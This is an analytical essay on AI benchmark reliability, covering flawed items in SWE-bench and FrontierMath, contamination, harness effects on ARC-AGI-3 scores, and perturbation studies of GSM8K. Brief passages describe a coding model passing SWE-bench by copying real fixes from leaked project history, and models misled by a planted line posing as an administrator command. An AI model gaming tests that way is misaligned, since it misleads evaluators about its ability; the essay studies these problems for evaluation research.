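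These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also describes papers rather than benchmarks, and a sloppy paper can introduce a good benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks directly, on the premise that tests of the same ability should agree with one another and tests of different abilities should not. Bean and colleagues also covered only peer-reviewed work, so they missed benchmarks that companies release on their own, such as SWE-bench Verified, which for a time developers routinely cited when they launched a new model.

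### Checking the items

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the problem was fixed, and has to write a fix. Grading software then runs tests the model hasn't seen, most importantly those a programmer submitted with the original fix.

Programmers write such tests to check their own fix, so other good fixes may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which a user complained that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a fix had to display a warning worded exactly like the original programmer's. The complaint didn't mention a warning, and the model couldn't see the discussion that the wording came from.

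OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people judging each one. It removed any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of them, and picked 500 of the rest to make SWE-bench Verified. The score of its model GPT-4o, with the best available harness, rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the new set wasn't simply easier, and the original had understated the models' ability.

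Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed SWE-bench Verified for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading entries had solved. They examined 40 of these, judged 14 invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, a rate they considered relatively low.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review by the company, covering 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common was a test that required some detail of the original fix. One test passed only if the model had created a function called `get_annotation`, a name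 the task description did not mention. Other tests checked for changes that the description did not request. In one case the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, but the description mentioned only one of them.

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, but that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for its model. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. This is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. It is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate, and I suspect that the number of reviewers explains much of the gap, because each extra reviewer is another chance to notice a fault. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page for the organisation's own results, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still repeats the estimate of 5% to 10%.

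OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had its model GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to draw out what they remembered about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model could recite the description and the fix, including the line numbers, from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many of the 500 tasks were affected or how much this had raised any model's score. A model that can recite a fix when pressed may not have relied on that memory during the test.

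OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

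Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro had the opposite fault, in that their tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many such tasks, because it covered only tasks that a model often failed, and models tend to pass lenient tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines the separate question of whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passes the tests.

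Even mathematics tests, where an answer is either right or wrong, can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written by expert mathematicians for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch first estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, after an AI-assisted review, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* put the share with fatal errors at about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which covers the revised version released in June, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

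Very few people can check a problem that takes a specialist days to solve, which is presumably part of the reason for such a large miss. AI systems can now help with the checking. But if reviewers look hardest at problems where good models disagree with the official answer, they will catch cases where the models are right and the answer key is wrong, and tend to miss those where both are wrong in the same way.

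Epoch AI has since tried to remove human marking altogether. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 mathematical conjectures, for which models must write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Errors can then only come from the translation of the problems into Lean. An AI system translated 18 of the 68, and Epoch warns that mistakes may remain.

### What faulty items do to a score

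A model that solved every sound task in SWE-bench Verified and failed all 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, or 418 out of 500. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, about 405 tasks. If none of those were faulty, the leading model had solved 97% of the sound tasks, and most of the 19 points it missed were due to faulty tasks rather than a lack of skill.

The same thing may have happened with FrontierMath. Before the revision, Epoch AI had estimated that models at the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, even with many attempts. That is close to the share of problems later found to have no fatal errors, so errors in the test may explain part of the models' apparent limit. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* also reports that faults in two problems had kept several OpenAI models from getting credit for correct answers.

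A score above the ceiling raises the opposite worry. A model that scored 90% on SWE-bench Verified would have passed at least 32 of the faulty tasks, even though their tests reject correct solutions. One obvious way to do that is to have seen the expected solutions in training, so a very high score on a faulty benchmark can be a reason for suspicion.

A model can pass a faulty test without having seen the fix, because the test rejects only some of the correct answers. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets annotations, so a model could choose it independently. A thorough programmer might notice all three problems in a function when the report mentions only one. The exact wording of a warning is much harder to guess. Suppose one in three models that hadn't seen the fix would choose the right function name, and nearly all that had seen it would. A pass would then be about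 three times as likely from a model that had seen the fix. For the exact wording of a long warning, the ratio could easily be in the thousands. The suspicion that a model has seen the fixes should therefore depend on which faulty tasks it passed, and the overall score doesn't show that.

OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. With a one-in-ten chance on each of the 82 faulty tasks, the model would be expected to pass about eight. So either it had seen some of the solutions, or the tasks were easier to guess than the engineers thought. On one task, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description omitted, and roughly which software version had introduced it. This knowledge came from outside the task, but a programmer who knew the software well might have had it too.

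The best result on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. The model with that result therefore passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. If we treat each task's main fault as its only one, lenient tests can account for about 30 of these passes by the agents' count, or 69 by the engineers'. That leaves at least 26 or 36 passes, respectively, on tasks with some other fault, such as a test that was too strict or a misleading description.

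However, broken tasks can't explain all of the progress on SWE-bench Pro. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of about 417 tasks. Even if all 249 tasks the engineers called broken had gone from fail to pass, at least 168 of the gains would have been on tasks that nobody had found fault with. Contamination or better harnesses could explain some of those gains, but probably not all of them.

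Faulty items can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose about a sixth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. One model solves 95% of the sound tasks and 5% of the faulty ones. A second model, which has seen more of the solutions, solves 90% of the sound tasks and 50% of the faulty ones. The first scores about 80% and the second about 83%, although the first is better at the job. This is most likely to happen among the top models, which all solve nearly all of the sound tasks, so their ranking depends on the faulty ones.

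Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. Most of FrontierMath is private, so models have had less chance to learn the expected answers, and the errors seem to have lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts. Rankings on ImageNet also held up better than scores.

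### When the developer is the auditor

OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified, promoted it, reported its own models' scores on it, audited it, and then told everyone to stop using it. There is a decent case for letting a developer do all this. OpenAI had the resources to run a model 64 times on every task and have six engineers read each difficult one, and it could read its own models' reasoning. It had also warned about contamination when it launched the benchmark. It has since publicly withdrawn its support for two benchmarks it had recommended, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to look good.

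The main objection to these audits is that the developer chooses what to examine. OpenAI audited tasks that its own model had failed, so it was bound to find flaws that excused failures and unlikely to find undeserved passes. It also chose when to audit SWE-bench Verified, and did so after progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A developer could make a habit of retiring tests once scores stop improving. I don't think this fully explains OpenAI's decisions, since it gave up on SWE-bench Pro while scores were still rising fast, but readers should be able to judge a test without guessing at a company's motives.

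Outsiders did part of this auditing earlier and with far fewer resources. Brand and Denain warned of a high risk of contamination eight months before OpenAI published its evidence, although they seem to have underestimated the number of faulty tests. Independence from developers doesn't guarantee a careful audit either, as Epoch's first estimate for its own benchmark shows.

### What an audit can't show

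OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real-world software development. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because human intelligence comes from a kind of complex system that no model can capture. They cite the audit in reply to people who point to rising benchmark scores. This reply has some force, since a contaminated test is weak evidence of ability.

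The audit doesn't show the models' claimed "inability to cope with novel situations". Suppose you thought it 50% likely that a model was good at fixing software, and a high score raised this to 80%. If the score turned out to be worthless, your estimate should return to 50%. Lowering it further would require evidence that the model fails at sound tasks.

Landgrebe and Smith also mention tests that reject correct solutions, but this fault makes models look worse than they are rather than better. They contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, though they concede that the Pro tasks are harder. The 23% dates from when SWE-bench Pro was new, and by the time their essay appeared in October 2026, the best score was at least 80.3%. About 30% of the Pro tasks are broken, so the higher score isn't a reliable measure of ability either.

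## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

Even if every test item is sound, a model's score can depend on the harness, the software around the model. An evaluator can easily test this by giving the same model the same items twice, changing only the harness, and comparing the scores. The best-known example is GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 under different harnesses in September 2026. Which claims about Astra each score supports depends on how ARC-AGI-3 works.

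### The games and the score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, then sees how the grid changes. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, the games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation published 25 games and held back 110. It tests commercial models on 55 of the held-back games, which it calls semi-private because it has to send them to the companies' servers, and uses the other 55 for a competition.

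The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a is the player's number of actions on a level and h is the human baseline, the level score is

S = (h / a)².

A player who takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one who takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus, and an unfinished level earns no credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a player who matches the baseline on three levels and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a system can compute for any length of time between moves without losing credit.

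For the baseline, the foundation paid about 500 members of the public to play games they had never seen. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished that level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in that somebody finished each one, but a typical person would score far below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Treating 100% as the ordinary human level therefore risks false denial.

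### Astra with two harnesses

When a model plays a long game, it sees only what the harness sends it before each move. Before it replies, Astra also produces reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to customers. The harness's designers have to decide whether to return this reasoning on later moves and what to do when the history gets too long for the model to read.

ARC Prize's Standard harness sends the earlier grids and the model's visible replies back to the model, but not its private reasoning. It invites the model to include notes for later turns in its reply. When the history passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. The Provider Adapter harness also sends back the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and it summarizes a long history (OpenAI calls this "compaction") instead of dropping the oldest turns.

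*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives scores and costs on the semi-private games at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
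| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better and cost less at every setting. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored 34 points higher than its best result with the Standard harness. The six Provider Adapter scores are so close that their order probably means little, especially since ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* is to run each test only once. The well-known 99.9% is the highest of the six scores, which average about 98%.

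At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Astra strangely scored only 17.5% at low effort with the Standard harness, half of what it scored with no reasoning effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Chance could be part of the explanation, because a model's score on a single game can vary a great deal. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash twice on one game with a close copy of the Standard harness, and it scored 58% and 18%. But averaging over 55 games removes most of this variation. If every game varied as much as that one, independently of the others, the difference between two complete runs would have a standard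 deviation of about 5 points. A gap of nearly 18 points would then be very unlikely, unless something went wrong with a whole run.

Another possible explanation, still untested, is that the setting changes where Astra reasons. With private reasoning switched off ("none"), the model has to work things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do a little reasoning in private, which the harness then deletes. If so, "none" should lose its advantage when the harness keeps private reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, which does keep it, "none" scored slightly below "low". ARC Prize publishes replays of its tests, so someone could check whether Astra wrote fuller notes at "none".

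### The comparison that spread

In *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch post, OpenAI lists Astra's 99.9% in the same table row as 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says in a footnote that it used a different harness for Astra; the two lower figures came from the Standard harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, and TNW itself had published it without mentioning the difference in harnesses.

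With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase, but the comparison that spread also includes the 37 points Astra gained from the change of harness. Using OpenAI's harness for both models would be just as fair, but that comparison needs Sol's score on the semi-private games with that harness. The nearest figure OpenAI has published, 38.3%, is for the public games.

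TNW describes OpenAI as having declared the "AGI era" on the strength of the 99.9%. ARC Prize saw the same result and said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation's reasons are that the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

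ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but it doesn't treat success as proof of AGI. People who think the Standard harness is an unfair handicap will reject the requirement. They could still accept that a system might master every game and be unable to do many other things, because that point doesn't depend on the harness.

### What the model forgets

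OpenAI had found the harness problem two months before it released Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its 7.8% on simple puzzles looked odd. OpenAI's researchers examined its attempts and found that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress. The harness gave Sol a record of its moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move. As the history grew, Sol also lost access to the early moves.

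OpenAI reran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that the higher score was closer to real use, because it trains its models with retained reasoning and uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. It had an interest in that conclusion. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the two settings, because OpenAI changed them together.

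The experiment casts some doubt on earlier interpretations of low scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored below 0.5%. Someone reading such a trace can easily blame the model for confusion that the harness caused.

Lencevicius, who works at Microsoft, tried to separate the causes by testing Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games and changing one component at a time. The model averaged 9% with the Standard harness. When the harness summarised old turns instead of dropping them, its average rose to 63%, even though the model still got none of its private reasoning back. Removing the sentence that invites the model to take notes lowered the average to 36%. Restoring the private reasoning, still without that sentence, raised it to 72%.

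On these games, a summary and an invitation to take notes gave nearly as much benefit as the full Provider Adapter. But Lencevicius counted only one run per game for each set-up, and using a different run of one game would raise the 36% to 50%. The study also used games on which the two harnesses were already known to give very different scores, so the effects are probably smaller on the other games.

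Another of Lencevicius's experiments suggests why memory matters so much. A small OpenAI model saw a fact early in a made-up task and needed it much later, after the harness had dropped the turn that contained it. The model succeeded in all 200 attempts when it could look the fact up again, but in 15 of 200 when it couldn't, about what it would get by guessing among the ten options. It never failed when the harness kept the full history. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern, with 200 successes with lookup and none without it.

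In ARC-AGI-3, a player discovers the rules by experimenting. A model that forgets them can experiment again, but the extra actions lower its score. The choice of memory system should therefore matter a lot for long, exploratory tasks and much less for short questions that contain everything the model needs.

The made-up task also gives some idea of how well models take notes. When Lencevicius added the sentence from the Standard harness that invites the model to take notes, the OpenAI model's success rate on facts it couldn't look up rose only from 7.5% to 28.5%. It wrote down the necessary fact in 21.5% of attempts and used it correctly every time, so its main weakness was choosing what to write down.

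### Harnesses built by outsiders

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it said official scores would use no harness beyond a fixed prompt and a simple record of the game. It had commissioned researchers to build more elaborate harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness from Duke University and 97.1% with it. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

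The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that improvements from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but its own example is less clear. The Duke harness seems to have helped greatly with one game and not at all with another, and neither is among the three games that, according to the paper, the researchers worked on. The 97.1% score on the first game also shows that the earlier zero there didn't come from an inability to read the grid.

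Claude Opus 5, a later model, scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's official test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for the same model with Strands' developer toolkit. The harness saves every grid and move to a file, which the model can search by writing and running small programs. This builds on the central idea of *PRO-LONG* (2026). Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

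That number matches the 25 public games, and *Schema* (2026), a paper about another harness, confirms that the held-back games are not generally available to researchers. The 99.95% is therefore almost certainly a result on the public games, while the official 30.16% comes from the semi-private ones. TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, but doesn't say which games Nvidia used. They were probably also public. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outsiders can post their results, uses the public games for ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation doesn't normally verify the scores.

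A perfect score on public games can mean very little. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves. Strands published its code, so anyone can check that it doesn't do something similar. It is harder to rule out that a harness designer learned from the games which tools would help, or that the games were in a recent model's training data.

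We also can't adjust for the difference in difficulty between the public and semi-private games. The March paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's scores with the Standard harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the March paper's description. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem, since it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones.

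Letting a model write programs may also change the ability that the test measures. When ARC Prize tried Astra with the PRO-LONG harness, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then extended it to handle combat and moving patrols. Such a program can try thousands of sequences of moves without taking an action in the game. Astra still had to work out the rules first, which is a large part of what the game tests. But the human testers had no computer to search for solutions, and ARC Prize attributes results with PRO-LONG to the model and its tools together.

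### Other benchmarks and faulty service

Harnesses make a smaller but still considerable difference on coding tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The best published score on that benchmark rose by only 6 points in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it, so a change of harness could look like a year of progress. Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its own harness for the benchmark in February 2026, which complicates comparisons with its older results.

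Epoch AI tested one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, using different prompts and settings, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, a difference of that size can be due to chance. This result fits the pattern in Lencevicius's experiments, since self-contained questions don't depend on earlier turns.

The provider that runs a model can matter more than the prompt. Epoch AI sent the same questions to several providers of the same open model. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best providers and below 40% with the worst. Some providers rejected requests when they were busy, and others cut answers short. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times, then counted a failed request as a wrong answer. It normally removes such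 errors before publishing a score, so a careful evaluator would report a smaller gap. An evaluator who didn't notice the errors would conclude that the model knew much less science than it does.

A faulty set-up can also inflate a model's score. A coding model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because the test environment included each project's later history, where the model could look up the real fix and copy it.

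### A common harness or the developer's own

The main argument for a common harness is that it keeps the skill of harness designers out of the comparison. If each developer can adjust the harness until its own model does well, a higher score may reflect more adjustment. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, gives fairness as its reason for using a uniform harness in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A minimal harness also makes the model do more for itself. Deciding what is worth remembering is arguably part of learning a new game, and the Standard harness tests it.

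However, a common harness can still favour some models over others. Deleting private reasoning will do the most harm to a model trained to rely on it, and less to one that reasons in its visible replies. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, some of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 came from the difference between interfaces.

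The comparison with people is also uneven. ARC Prize's human testers remembered why they had made their last move. If a person forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a few notes to go on, we would expect them to play badly, but we wouldn't conclude that they were bad at working out rules. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, coping with erased reasoning looks like an auxiliary demand. It is reasonable to expect AGI to notice the problem and take better notes, but a model that fails to do so may still be very good at learning games.

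After OpenAI published its July experiment, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet proposed ruling out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings that a developer offers to all its customers. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between developers, but thought it acceptable if everyone clearly reports the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results for both of its harnesses.

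The Provider Adapter fits Chollet's description, which is one reason to credit Astra for its score. Another is that the harness contains no hints about the games and no human-designed strategy. It returns the model's own reasoning and a condensed version of its history, so the model has to work out each game itself. Opus 4.6's 97.1% with the Duke harness is weaker evidence of the model's ability because researchers designed that harness knowing some of the games.

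The 99.9% is still a score for Astra combined with a particular way of handling its memory. A business that builds software on Astra without those settings may get a result closer to the Standard one. The memory setup in OpenAI's own products is also changing. In the launch post, OpenAI announced a different memory system for Codex, in which Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier work, and said that this system will become the default within weeks.

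The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. The ARC-AGI-3 paper notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique researchers applied to a model from outside, and that OpenAI later built it into its commercial models. The paper predicts that the best harness ideas will be built into models too. It also acknowledges that a model may already be using tools on the developer's servers, where a tester can't see them, so even an official score "without a harness" may include some help from tools.

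Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and leading commercial products for finding the limits of current capabilities. Astra's Standard result measures how much better it is than Sol under the same minimal conditions. Its Provider Adapter result shows that it can learn unfamiliar grid games as efficiently as people when it keeps its own reasoning. For assessing a dangerous ability, results from the strongest available harness matter most, because people who want to misuse a model won't limit themselves to a minimal harness.

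One success with a harness that supplies no answers is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a failure with a minimal harness doesn't show that it can't until someone has tried better harnesses. Sol's score on the public games, for example, nearly tripled without any change to the model.

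## Experiments that change the questions

Researchers can test whether a high score reflects ability or familiarity with the questions by changing details that shouldn't matter. Someone who can do school arithmetic does it as well with pears as with apples, so if a model's score falls when the fruit changes, part of the original score came from something other than arithmetic.

Researchers can alter details of existing questions, build a different test of the same ability, or create new questions following the original procedure, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet. In each case, a change meant to be irrelevant may make the questions harder, ambiguous or impossible, and then even a capable system will do worse.

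### New questions by the old recipe

By 2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that had been public since 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, to see how much of this performance came from contamination. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without using language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems on which the answers disagreed.

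The team also checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

The most affected models did about 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

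Even the affected models could solve new problems. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Of the French company Mistral's models, only the largest showed no loss. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. Evidence that a model has seen a question therefore doesn't show that it needed to see it to answer correctly.

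### New names, new numbers and useless clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. They also made questions with an extra clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

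| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Useless clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. The results for new names and numbers support this only weakly. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that all models did worse, but their table shows o1-mini gaining 1.5 points. The original score rests on only 100 questions, so a score of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, yet they treat the original score as exact in their statistical test. They concede that the drops are not significant under a different test, proposed by Ivanova and colleagues, which treats both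 sets of questions as samples.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied this, and after adjusting for the difference, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Another analysis looked at Phi-2, one of the eight. It no longer did significantly worse on the altered questions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so its trouble seems to have been with calculating large numbers rather than working out what to calculate.

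With only 100 original questions, this re-evaluation can't rule out a drop of a few points for the other 12 models. It also covered only models of modest size, none of them recent.

The drops from useless clauses are much too large to be chance, and some of the answers are plainly wrong. When a question asked what Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices. But another question asks how much more the sourdough loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official solution ignores the donation, but a sensible reader could take the "if" as a request to leave out the donated items, as o1-preview and o1-mini did. School problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, so some pupils might make the same assumption. Testing people on these questions, as Zhang and colleagues did with theirs,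 would show how much of the drop is due to the wording.

### What happens with newer models

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models and settings, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Changing names and numbers lowered their scores by 2.4 points on average, compared with a median of 5.9 points for the 25 models of 2024. Most of that difference comes from testing different models, because the 2024 list consisted mainly of small open ones. The four OpenAI models on it lost an average of only 1.3 points. GPT-5 lost the same amount in 2026, and GPT-5.1 lost 5.2, both at medium effort. This kind of change never affected strong models much, and there is no clear sign that it affects them less now. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) also reports a drop for every model it tested on these questions.

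Singh and colleagues went further and rewrote the stories, so that a bacterium infecting people might become a spreading rumour, while keeping the calculation and the answer. Scores fell by 4.0 points on average, and by 8.3 when the names and numbers changed too. However, their procedure favours hard rewrites. A rewrite on which three older models all agreed had to pass an extra filter to stay in the set, while those on which they disagreed were kept automatically. With the strictest filter, the average relative drop on some sets rose to about 28%.

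Some rewrites also change the question. In one version of a problem, Arjun goes to a store with $1,100, buys 4 packs of crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, and leaves with $11, so he bought 1,088 pretzels. In a version that models often get wrong, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets at the same prices and ended up with 1% of her money as change. Read literally, this means she spent the whole $1,100 and bought 1,099 of the $1 baskets. But the method keeps 1,088 as the correct answer, so a model that reads the sentence literally will be marked wrong.

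Singh and colleagues' results on other benchmarks are more informative about contamination. Rewriting questions from a 2022 benchmark lowered scores by about 5%. The drop was negligible for a benchmark from mid-2024, and there was none for one from November 2025. We would expect this pattern if models had memorised parts of the older tests, but it could be a coincidence, since there are only three benchmarks and they test different things.

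*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) made more severe changes, expanding the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests for four models, the strongest of which were o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled paraphrases, misspellings and odd formatting well. All four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem. All four also fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the question came with conflicting instructions, such as a line posing as a command from an administrator. This second failure is weak evidence of poor arithmetic, because developers train models to follow instructions, and a model that follows the wrong one may still be able to solve the problem.

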